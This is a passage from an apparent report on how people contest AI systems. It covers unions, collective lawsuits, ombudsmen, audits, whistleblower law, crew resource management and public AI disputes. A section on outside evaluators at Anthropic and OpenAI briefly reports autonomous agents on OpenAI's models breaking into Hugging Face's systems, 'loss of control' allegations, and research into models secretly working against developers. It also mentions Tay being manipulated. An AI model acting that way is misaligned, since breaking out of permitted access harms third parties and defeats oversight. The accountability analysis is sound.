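Organising lets people share the cost of a dispute and learn from others who have been through one. But appeals procedures mostly treat people as individuals. Cohen and Suzor describe how campaigners often need personal contacts or a scandal to get a technology company's attention, and how companies listen more to groups that bring in revenue.

Trade unions are in a stronger position because they can bargain and strike. In July 2025, after a strike of nearly 11 months, American video game performers ratified a contract that requires companies to get their consent before making digital replicas of them. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, or an arbitration ruling before introducing technology that monitors staff. Since 2021, it has also been easier for these councils to call in an expert on AI.

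The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, extends some of this to people who work through apps. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before making major changes to automated management systems. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay for an expert to help the representatives. The underpaid riders could have this expert check how the app measures distance. Benefit claimants and loan applicants have no comparable body to represent them, and they can't go on strike.

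Groups may be able to bring a collective claim, in which one court case covers many people. This should suit small losses, but Cohen and Suzor list several obstacles. A new kind of harm may not fit any existing legal claim, a company's terms of service may restrict class actions, and courts may require proof of each person's loss. In *Lloyd v Google*, a consumer campaigner sued on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked in secret, and suggested damages of £750 each. The UK Supreme Court stopped the claim in 2021 because he had not shown what each user had suffered. Proving that separately for each user would have cost more than most of them could win.

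Discrimination claims can be easier to combine. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, who was suing the software company Workday over its applicant screening, invite other rejected applicants aged 40 and over to join his claim. They all alleged that the same system had put them at a disadvantage, but the judge did not decide in this ruling whether it had.

Cohen and Suzor want groups to have a say before harm occurs. One possibility is the data cooperative, an organisation that would bargain with AI developers over the use of its members' data. They also want formal access to depend on published criteria rather than invitations. They suggest that the bodies that write technical standards, which industry has long dominated, let members publish dissenting opinions and compete for the chair.

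They also want several channels to exist at once, so that groups can combine pressure from each. Complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press reports that began with a whistleblower, a class action, Senate inquiries and a royal commission all helped expose Robodebt. It is hard to say which of these mattered most.

Organised groups can misuse their influence too. In 2016, loosely coordinated Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abuse. The geographer Yu-Shan Tseng found that well-connected citizens exploited the rules of online participation schemes in Madrid and Taiwan. Cohen and Suzor reply that people will coordinate whether or not the rules allow for it, and that hidden coordination is harder to scrutinise. This is a good argument for recognising groups openly, though such recognition does little for people too isolated or busy to form one.

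### Separation of powers

Dividing power makes it harder to abuse, which is the idea behind the institutionalised distrust discussed earlier. Cohen and Suzor add that dividing power makes powerful people explain themselves, because they need the cooperation of others who can question them. They adopt Braithwaite's ideal of many "semi-autonomous" bodies, each independent enough to do its job but not so independent that nobody can check it.

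The failed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive shows why an oversight body needs to give reasons for its decisions. In November 2023 the company's non-profit board, which was supposed to protect its public mission, dismissed Sam Altman without giving staff or investors a clear and persuasive reason. The board had not tried to convince them, but it turned out to depend on their support. They put pressure on the board, Altman returned within days and most of the board resigned. Cohen and Suzor argue that a body with the power to remove someone outright has little incentive to explain how it uses that power.

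Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) apply the same principle to the AI systems that moderate online speech. They propose separating the functions that a platform now combines and using "contesting algorithms" to test the platform's own, much as opposing lawyers test each other's cases.

Among public institutions, courts have the strongest powers. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag people for possible fraud. Civil rights groups brought the case and the trade union federation FNV joined them, so the challenge did not depend on a flagged person finding out they had been flagged and suing. But courts can act only when someone brings a case, and they can only apply existing law.

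An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies free of charge and can look for patterns across them, but can usually only make recommendations. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 and recommended improvements, such as clearer letters, without deciding whether the scheme was legal. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office, which had not received all the legal advice it needed.

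The office did better in August 2025, when it reported that an automated system had cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024, although the law had by then changed to require officials to consider each person's circumstances first. Few of those jobseekers could have known that the software had not been updated after the law changed.

Regulators can demand evidence and impose fines, as the Dutch data protection authority did with Uber. They also choose which complaints to pursue, and the Uber complaint took six years.

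Cohen and Suzor would add checks inside companies and along their supply chains. Engineers could be required to hold a licence, and lose it if they cut corners. A government buying an AI system could write conditions into the contract and let public interest groups enforce them. Rotterdam, for instance, could have required Accenture to test its fraud model against the older methods, and allowed a claimants' group to sue if Accenture didn't.

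People in these roles need protection from dismissal and from conflicts of interest. Cohen and Suzor cite what happened to several ethics boards. Google dissolved one after employees objected to some of its members. Twitter's new owner dissolved its Trust and Safety Council. Most members of the board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

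### Independent information

People can't challenge an AI system through a court or a union if everything they know about it comes from its owner. Even accurate disclosure can steer attention. Cohen and Suzor cite evidence that online platforms' archives of political advertisements have influenced which stories journalists cover during elections.

Public algorithm registers, which list the systems that public bodies use, are the cheapest remedy. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. In March 2025 a parliamentary committee reported that the register had only 33 records that January. Campaign groups can use a register to find where to start, but a department that leaves out a controversial system faces little penalty.

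Outside audits can examine AI systems more closely if somebody checks that the audits happen. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit of them and publish a summary. The city department that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one breaking it. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the same companies and in December 2025 reported at least 17 possible breaches. The department had largely waited for complaints, which rejected applicants seldom make because they don't know what screened them.

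Researchers can look for patterns themselves if they can get the data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives them a right to data from the largest platforms, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request data that isn't public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. This right gives researchers much more leverage than a voluntary request would, but it covers platforms and search engines rather than lenders or employers.

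Journalists and campaigners often rely on freedom of information law. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on an internal analysis of the DWP's fraud model for Universal Credit advances, which the department had released to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The analysis showed that the model selected people for investigation unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The DWP kept using the model, but critics could now use the department's own analysis to challenge its assurance that the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination.

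No such law applies to most private companies. Cohen and Suzor suggest giving the public a right to request information from AI companies, with random audits to check whether they answer honestly. Companies could still withhold trade secrets, but others could challenge the refusal. Cohen and Suzor also want to stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit and, like Laux, want companies to change auditors regularly.

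Their most practical proposal may be a public database where people report problems themselves. Turkopticon, a website where workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk review the people who hire them, already does something similar. If 500 of our riders uploaded the distances recorded by their phones, they could expose the undercounting without seeing the company's code. They would also find one another, which would help them organise.

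### Ensemble contestability

These institutions mostly respond to a particular wrong. In *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems*, the legal philosopher Delacroix (2022) asks whether people will still be able to challenge a system in five years.

She gives two reasons to doubt it. First, society changes, so what a model learned from one year's applicants may be useless for the next year's. Second, law and ethics depend on people continuing to argue about conflicting values and demand better ways of doing things, and people who leave such questions to a machine may lose the ability to ask them. COHUBICOL's *keep the change preserving hermeneutical justice and normative agency in law* describes her fear that "normative holidays" will let our "normative muscles" waste away.

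Delacroix's *Ensemble Contestability* defines its title term as "Incentivizing not just individual but collective contestation over time." An ordinary right of appeal gives each person a reason to object once, about their own case. Delacroix wants systems that also give groups a reason to keep questioning the standards those systems use to judge people.

A benefits office could apply this to a fraud model by dropping each risk factor after two years unless officials justified it again, letting caseworkers and claimants' groups object to a factor jointly, and paying the costs of any group whose objection led to a change. Somebody would then regularly ask why having an adult son should raise a woman's score, even if no claimant had appealed.

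If the office rewarded every objection, it would get many weak ones, but if it paid only for successful ones, poor groups might not risk the expense. Officials would also decide which objections succeeded unless someone independent did so. Ensemble contestability therefore needs the divided powers that Cohen and Suzor describe, and it adds a reason to use them before a scandal.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

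The companies that build the most advanced AI models are hard for outsiders to challenge, because some of the most serious risks arise inside them, before anyone else can use a model. In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models went rogue and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI.

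The researchers' visit was planned for two days but took six, spread over three trips. They received more complete records only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

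In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

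| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves individual team members |
| Who they are | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Models, data and records agreed for each assessment |
| What they don't see | Customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, model architecture | The staff messaging system, and whatever falls outside the agreed scope |
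| Whom they can talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them | Apollo can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and can ask for others |
| Who controls publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can redact narrow categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic gives the outside evaluator METR access much closer to an employee's. METR's staff have company hardware and office space, and they can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture because evaluators may also work for rivals, but it may share them after an internal review if the need is great enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

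Only METR gets these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially independent of it, but Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to businesses. Cohen and Suzor's rule against auditors selling other services was meant to prevent conflicts like this.

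The outside assessments of OpenAI are narrower. METR will study one large training run, and Apollo will spend four months examining whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests and can't publish results about models used only internally. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The commentator Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

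Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from an employee's tip unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The company told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

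Between August and October 2026, in a review separate from the embedded team's work, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models and concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take its judgement largely on trust.

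Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, making the risks worse. That may be true, but Anthropic is deciding for itself whether the redactions are justified. A referee for AI evaluations, like the regulator or court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, could examine the redacted evidence without publishing it.

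The evaluators' independence is fragile because either company can stop inviting them. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. The attorney general of California, by contrast, doesn't need OpenAI's permission to continue his lawsuit against it. He sued in November 2026, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

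The capability to organise is the least developed of the three conditions. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Employees can also exert pressure, as Altman's return in 2023 showed. But neither gives the public a way to request an assessment or choose an assessor. A union worried about a model's effects on its members would have to persuade METR to take an interest, and its question would also have to fall within the agreed scope.

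### Protection for whistleblowers

Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 raised doubts about its commitment to embedded assessment. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Zvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make the remaining staff more cautious with evaluators.

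California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. It bars these companies from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and it requires the largest companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, and only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the relevant authority. An engineer who takes concerns to METR or a journalist can't rely on it, though other employment laws may help.

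The EU's protection for whistleblowers is broader in some ways. Since August 2026 its Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go public after the authorities fail to act. But the harm must amount to a breach of the Act, and many of its duties don't apply yet. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed wider federal protection in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025.

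These laws mainly protect people who report something dangerous or illegal. Much of what assessors need to hear is more ordinary, such as that a team rushed a test or ignored a warning. Contracts between companies and assessors could protect people who share this information by allowing private interviews with any employee, which METR has asked for.

### Legitimacy without power

Critics worry that such bodies mainly make companies look responsible. A company can announce that independent experts have examined its models, and most people will never learn how many pages it redacted. The same complaint applies to an ombudsman whose recommendations a department ignores, or to a bias audit that nobody enforces.

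This objection can be tested. An assessor has some power if it can publish a finding that the company disputes and still keep its access. It has more if the company then delays a release, changes a system or pays compensation, and had not already planned to. It would have more still if a referee could overturn a redaction, or if people outside the company could demand an investigation.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, but METR will face a harder test when a finding threatens a profitable release.

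Assessors can have power over a company without visible conflict, since the company may behave better if it expects to be checked. To test whether assessors would notice a problem, the company could let a third party plant a few known faults in its records and count how many the assessors find. It could also publish every recommendation it receives, with what it did about each and by when, so that readers could easily see if it accepted only those it could follow without giving anything up.

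## What norms and habits make people willing to object?

A tribunal or an outside assessor can do little for people who never object. Most people never do, even where most appeals succeed, as in Medicare Advantage. Practical obstacles such as cost explain part of why people don't use their right to object. But people also have to notice a harm, think somebody is responsible for it, and expect an objection to be worth the trouble.

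### Naming, blaming and claiming

Sociologists of law used to study mainly courts and the cases that reached them. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, compared this to building a theory of politics from voting patterns when most people don't vote. Because most potential disputes end long before anyone sees a lawyer, Felstiner and his colleagues looked at how disputes begin and divided the process into naming, blaming and claiming.

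Naming means recognising that an experience has been harmful. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to accept that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They began to claim compensation for asbestosis only after they saw this as a problem. Blaming means holding someone else at fault and believing that something could be done, so complaining about the weather does not count. Claiming means telling the person or organisation responsible and asking for a remedy.

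AI can keep people from naming a harm when the harm is something that doesn't happen. In 2019 Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported a test of an online advertisement for careers in science and technology, which they had meant to reach men and women equally. Over 20 per cent more men than women saw it. A woman who didn't see it lost a chance to apply for a job without experiencing anything she could name as a harm.

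Even if she had found out, she would also have struggled to blame anyone, because nobody had decided to exclude women. Advertisers pay more to reach young women, so a system designed to find the cheapest views showed the advertisement to men. Other people blame themselves. An applicant rejected by software may conclude that her CV was weak, and Felstiner and colleagues note that people who blame themselves are less likely to voice a grievance.

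People may also be less likely to blame a company when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies about sexist hiring. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated, and were less likely to find the company legally liable, because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. This was true even of Norwegian technology workers who said they knew a lot about AI.

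However, in the conference poster *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) found the opposite about motives. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects. These conflicting findings leave it unsettled whether using an algorithm generally protects a company from blame.

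Someone who does blame a company may still feel too ashamed or alone to make a claim. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman who said on a Chicago television programme that she had been strip-searched during a routine traffic stop and had won damages from the police. Hundreds of women then phoned the station with similar stories. They already knew what had happened to them, but hearing that she had won turned their shame into outrage.

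Even one ally can make it much easier to disagree. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they did so only about a quarter as often.

### Why help with appeals can widen a gap

Governments often respond to low appeal rates by making appeals cheaper. Felstiner and colleagues warn that this can increase inequality, because it helps people who have already recognised a harm and found someone to blame.

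Suppose a city's fraud model wrongly flags 1,000 people with degrees and 1,000 without, and 400 graduates and 100 non-graduates realise that the city has made a mistake. A quarter of those who realise it object, which makes 100 graduates and 25 non-graduates. The city then offers everyone free legal help, and the share who object doubles to a half. Now 200 graduates and 50 non-graduates object, so the gap has grown from 75 people to 150. If the city had instead told people clearly about their flags, and 400 people in each group had spotted the mistake, 100 from each group would have objected without legal help.

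It is hard to measure how many people fail to name a harm, because asking them about it may make them notice it. Fitzgerald and Dickins, in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, add that the stages blur into one another and that surveys cannot record many of the harms people haven't perceived. AI makes measurement easier in one respect, because an agency usually has a record of everyone its model scored. The agency could re-examine a random sample of flags, find the people it had wrongly flagged, and compare those who complained with those who didn't.

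### Digital resignation

People can also blame someone and then give up. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, call it "digital resignation" when people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In a 2015 survey of about 1,500 Americans by Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy, 58 per cent both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little.

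Draper and Turow regard resignation as a rational response and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. When a company buries a choice in jargon, customers have good reason to stop looking for it. The company can then cite the lack of complaints as evidence that customers are content.

Unlike someone with the healthy distrust discussed earlier, a resigned person no longer expects an objection to achieve anything, so better information may not help much. If a city tells claimants that a model has scored them but gives them no way to respond, they learn mainly that they are powerless. They would have more reason to object if the city also published how many objections had changed a score. This extrapolates from Draper and Turow, who write about consumer surveillance. People who depend on a benefit have both more to gain and more to fear from objecting than people who dislike an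 advertisement.

### Contestability by design

If objecting takes so much effort, organisations could take on some of the work. "Contestability by design" means designing a system from the start so that people can object. Much of it consists of working habits rather than software.

One such habit is inviting challenges during development, as Marco Almada proposed. Alfrink and colleagues' framework includes quality checks during development and after launch, as well as "agonistic" development, in which people with opposing interests argue over a system before it can harm anyone.

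The Collingridge dilemma makes both early and late challenges necessary. A new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

In *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (December 2025), Hirsbrunner and colleagues extend these habits beyond the people who design a system. They draw partly on their experience in VIKING, the German police AI project mentioned earlier (2021 to 2025), where they attended meetings and worked with the developers on ethical and legal problems. The table lists the practices they propose, with an example of each for a city's fraud model.

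| Who | Practice | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anticipate risks and ways to contest them | Ask who will hear from a claimant with a wrong score |
| Developers | Work with stakeholders throughout | Pay a claimants' group to attend every design meeting |
| Developers | Turn principles into checkable requirements | Test whether a reviewer can actually change a score |
| Deployers | Govern contestation after launch | Review the month's objections and record what changed |
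| Deployers | Build a culture of contestation | Give caseworkers time to question flags |
| Deployers | Reject AI | Decide not to buy the model |
| Overseers | Monitor from outside | Let researchers audit the scores |

Checkable requirements often turn into box-ticking. Hirsbrunner and colleagues accept this criticism but think detailed checklists can still help, because outsiders can learn from them the language developers use and where to look for flaws. For example, a claimants' group that has read a city's checklist can ask to see the test used for each ticked item.

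They also argue that many useful habits aren't tied to any one system. A city may replace its fraud model every few years, but it needs people who remember why the last one failed. They call this lasting ability to challenge AI a contestation culture, and warn that it takes considerable time and resources to build.

### The option not to build

Designers tend to see abandoning a system as failure, so Hirsbrunner and colleagues find it hard to imagine a design framework with an instruction to stop if people can't effectively contest the system. Someone other than the designers therefore has to make the decision not to build, preferably before anyone signs a contract.

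Procurement is a good time to object to an AI system, but outsiders have little access to the process. It is generally unclear whether third parties can challenge a public body's decision to buy one. Suppliers may withhold information as commercially confidential, and buyers may lack the expertise to know what to ask for. A city could make rejection more realistic by requiring every proposal to include the cost and expected results of using no AI. Someone whose career doesn't depend on the project could then compare the two options.

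Their study is largely conceptual. It combines their experience in the project with social theory and a reading of EU law, but does not measure whether organisations that adopt these practices receive more objections or correct more mistakes. They call for research that observes how people contest AI in practice, including cases where somebody prevents them from doing so.

*Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* (Maoro and Geierhos, 2025) describes a prototype that extracts information from police reports and includes controls and quality checks that let investigators question its findings. This could catch mistakes early, but it helps the investigator rather than the person named in the report, who may never learn that software processed it.

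Police forces can also assess themselves with the *Risk Assessment Questionnaire*, written by INTERPOL and UNICRI, a United Nations crime research institute. It is part of guidance that INTERPOL's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit* page dates to June 2023. According to Hirsbrunner and colleagues, two of its 24 questions concern how likely people are to suffer because users, or the people affected, can't challenge an AI system's outputs, and another concerns insufficient access to redress.

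Including these questions is useful because a police force might otherwise think only about accuracy. But the force rates itself, so one with no complaints procedure could take its lack of complaints as a sign that harm is unlikely. The answers would be more informative if the force had to report how many people had challenged the system and what happened to them.

### Professionals who question their tools

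Professionals are in a better position to object to an AI system than most of the people it affects, because they know the subject and use the system every day. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan want professionals to question AI as part of their ordinary work rather than through a separate appeal.

Their main example is predictive coding, which lawyers use to find documents that matter in a lawsuit. Lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from the sample and scores the rest. Suppose it shows lawyers only documents that score above 0.5, but 200 of the 5,000 documents that score between 0.3 and 0.5 are relevant. A lawyer may never think about those 200 if the supplier chose 0.5 as the default, but if she has to choose the threshold herself, she also has to ask how many relevant documents she is willing to miss.

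Kluttz and colleagues suggest that professionals should be able to vary a system's inputs, trace a prediction back to its sources, and record their disagreements, which developers could then learn from. They describe this as a research agenda rather than a set of proven techniques, and note that the evidence is mixed on whether explanations lead to better decisions.

The law can also encourage professionals to question their tools. Kluttz and colleagues cite a 1981 American case about pilots who had relied on a badly designed chart that showed terrain and elevation on different scales. An appeals court did not accept that it was reasonable to rely on the chart's graphics and ignore its words and figures, so it divided the fault. Being held partly at fault gives professionals a reason to check, but it is unfair if their employer gives them neither the time to check nor the authority to disagree,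 because they are then blamed for a system they don't control.

### Austrian employment counsellors

Front-line staff don't necessarily object to AI, even when they dislike their current software. *The taming of sociodigital anticipations* (2025) reports interviews with 23 employees of Austria's public employment service, held between August and October 2023. Seventeen worked directly with clients and six were managers. Many brought up an earlier plan to sort job seekers by algorithm. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes a system with three categories based on people's job prospects. The plan caused a public controversy, and the country's data protection authority blocked it in 2020.

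The counsellors complained that computers left them too little time for people. One estimated that he spent 80 per cent of his working time looking at systems and documents and 20 per cent talking to clients. Another called himself "a living form field". They worried that AI would treat clients as numbers, and that colleagues would start following it without thinking.

Even so, the counsellors generally hoped for more AI. They expected it to take over the paperwork and give them back time for clients, provided that humans made the final decisions. The study calls this "taming", because the counsellors coped with a threatening technology by imagining a version they could accept. They didn't organise against AI or question the wider policy of pushing people into work.

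This is a sensible position for a counsellor, but her interests differ from her client's. She may want a faster system that leaves her in charge, whereas a job seeker may object to being classified at all. An employment service that consults only its staff would probably hear more about clumsy forms than about objections to classification.

The interviews were about AI that the counsellors expected, so they don't show what people do with a system already in use. Managers also helped choose the interviewees, who may have been unusually interested in technology.

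Dolata (2024) likewise found that employment consultants mediate between the computer system and the client. This can help the client but hide the system's faults from the people who maintain it. Suppose the system keeps suggesting shop work to a man who can't stand for long, and his consultant enters a different occupation to get better suggestions. A one-click way to report the fault and see what came of the report would let her object to it as well as work around it.

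### Whistleblowing as a practice

Staff sometimes object to things no official channel covers. Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch (2016), in *Whistleblowing, Parrhesia and the Contestation of Truth in the Workplace*, treat whistleblowing as a social practice and distinguish two ways of organising it. In the vertical form, the organisation decides who may speak, about what, to whom and how. In the horizontal form, people speak frankly without waiting for permission, a practice the philosopher Michel Foucault discussed under the Greek name *parrhesia*.

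An AI company's hotline, which carries reports up the hierarchy, may work well for an engineer who finds that a colleague skipped a required test. It works less well for one who thinks the company shouldn't build the model, because the hotline's rules probably don't count building it as wrongdoing. Legal protection for whistleblowers has similar limits, as the last section explained. Munro (2025) argues that whistleblowers who break the rules where protection is weak can still serve democratic oversight. But they can also be mistaken or expose other people's private data, so someone independent needs to check what they disclose.

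*Whistleblower Subjectivities* (2020) criticises the common habit of admiring whistleblowers as heroes and emphasises their need for practical and material support. An engineer with a mortgage may find a lawyer and six months' pay more useful than praise. An organisation that relies on heroes will also miss most of its problems, because few people will risk their careers over a doubtful test result.

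### What airlines taught their crews

Airlines have tried to make it ordinary for crew members to object, and a 1978 crash shows why. That December, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the falling fuel level, but neither told him plainly that they had to land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

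US accident investigators recommended teaching captains to involve their crews and teaching the other crew members to be assertive. United Airlines started a full programme in 1981, and airlines around the world later adopted similar training, now called crew resource management. Captains learn to invite doubts, and junior crew practise raising them in stages, from a question to a warning, a direct challenge and, in an emergency, taking control.

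The investigators later reviewed 37 major US accidents from 1978 to 1990. In 31 of them, crew members had failed to notice or challenge one another's mistakes. The captain was flying in more than four-fifths of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns flying. This fits the idea that people find it harder to correct a superior.

Crew resource management training changes pilots' attitudes and behaviour, but its effect on accidents is less certain. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that trainees generally liked the training, came to value teamwork more, and often behaved differently in simulators. They couldn't establish whether it made flying safer. That effect is hard to measure because accidents are rare, and aircraft and warning systems improved over the same period. Robert Helmreich and colleagues reported in 1999 that the improved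 attitudes faded over time, even with refresher courses, and that a few pilots rejected the training altogether.

Trained airline crews still often keep quiet about safety concerns. In a 2012 study by Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote, 1,751 crew members at a European airline reported speaking up in only about half of the situations where they thought safety required it. Their reasons for staying silent included fear of damaging relationships and fear of punishment.

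Hospitals have copied the training with mixed results. In a 2010 study of US veterans' hospitals, deaths after surgery fell by 18 per cent in 74 hospitals that had trained their surgical teams and by 7 per cent in 34 that hadn't yet. The hospitals weren't assigned at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. In a randomised experiment published in 2016, a workshop on speaking up didn't detectably change how often anaesthetists challenged colleagues in a simulated operation.

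### How far the comparison holds

The comparison works best for people inside an organisation. A caseworker who doubts a fraud score is in a similar position to a first officer who doubts a captain, and could practise the same steps. She might first ask whether the score uses an old address, then warn that the claimant could lose her rent money, and finally refuse to stop the payment until someone has checked. Her manager has to learn to welcome these doubts, because the software can't.

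Pilots have a strong reason to speak up because they would die in a crash too. They also often find out within minutes whether they were right, whereas a caseworker may never learn that she approved a false accusation. Pilots can also report mistakes safely. NASA, which has no power to punish them, has collected confidential reports since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. A benefits office could offer its staff similar protections.

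The comparison with airline crews is much weaker for claimants, who don't work for the organization they are challenging. Nobody pays to train them, and the official they challenge may control their income. Teaching them to be assertive could backfire if officials treat assertiveness as a sign of guilt. It would make more sense to train officials first, as airlines did with captains, and to fund advisers who can object on a claimant's behalf.

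A benefits office could test such training by giving it to a random half of its teams, then comparing how many deliberately planted wrong flags the trained and untrained teams catch. It should also count how many correct flags each team rejects. If the trained teams reject more wrong flags and more correct ones, the training may only have made them more suspicious.

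## What happens when people contest AI in public?

When a caseworker talks her manager out of stopping a payment, there is rarely a public record, so researchers know far more about disputes that led to court cases, news coverage or street protests. Pi and colleagues compared 43 of these public disputes to find out who objects to AI, how institutions respond, and why some objections succeed.

The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "petition". With cases from the news and two earlier studies, this gave them 87 candidates. They dropped those without specific demands, and stopped when they learned nothing new from further cases. One researcher coded all 43 cases in the final set, two others each coded half, and they compared the results. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the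 first coder had missed a source, and settled these by discussion.

This method finds famous disputes. It misses the benefits office that corrects a mistake after one phone call and the claimant whose letters nobody answers. One of the earlier studies covered algorithms that institutions had abandoned, so the sample probably contains too many withdrawals. Pi and colleagues recorded an abandoned system in 16 of the 43 cases, but this doesn't mean people who contest AI have a 37 per cent chance of getting rid of it.

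### Challenges and responses

Pi and colleagues distinguish four kinds of challenger. Affected people usually object after they have lost something. Public-interest groups support them, or act for populations whose losses are hard to trace. Unions, professional bodies and groups of employees often object before any harm occurs. In 2018, for example, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Regulators can also act as challengers when they lack the power to enforce their decisions.

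People contest the five kinds of target described earlier, from a single output to the data centres behind it. Institutions respond in six main ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at a US eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
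| Restrict who can object, or where | Arkansas argued that people whose home care it had cut must finish its own appeals before going to court |
| Defend the algorithm | Boris Johnson called Britain's 2020 exam grading "robust" and "dependable" |
| Withhold information | A data centre developer required local representatives in Missouri to sign non-disclosure agreements |
| Make small concessions, or delay | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse staff and continued the monitoring |

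An institution that responds in one of these ways may still be in the right. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that a human operator is sometimes really to blame for a mistake, and a company that appeals against a fine may win.

Researchers found five factors that influence the result of a public challenge to AI: how clearly people can trace a tangible harm to someone responsible; whether challengers form a visible coalition; how much the institution would lose by giving in and whether it has an alternative; whether anyone can enforce a decision; and how challengers frame the problem.

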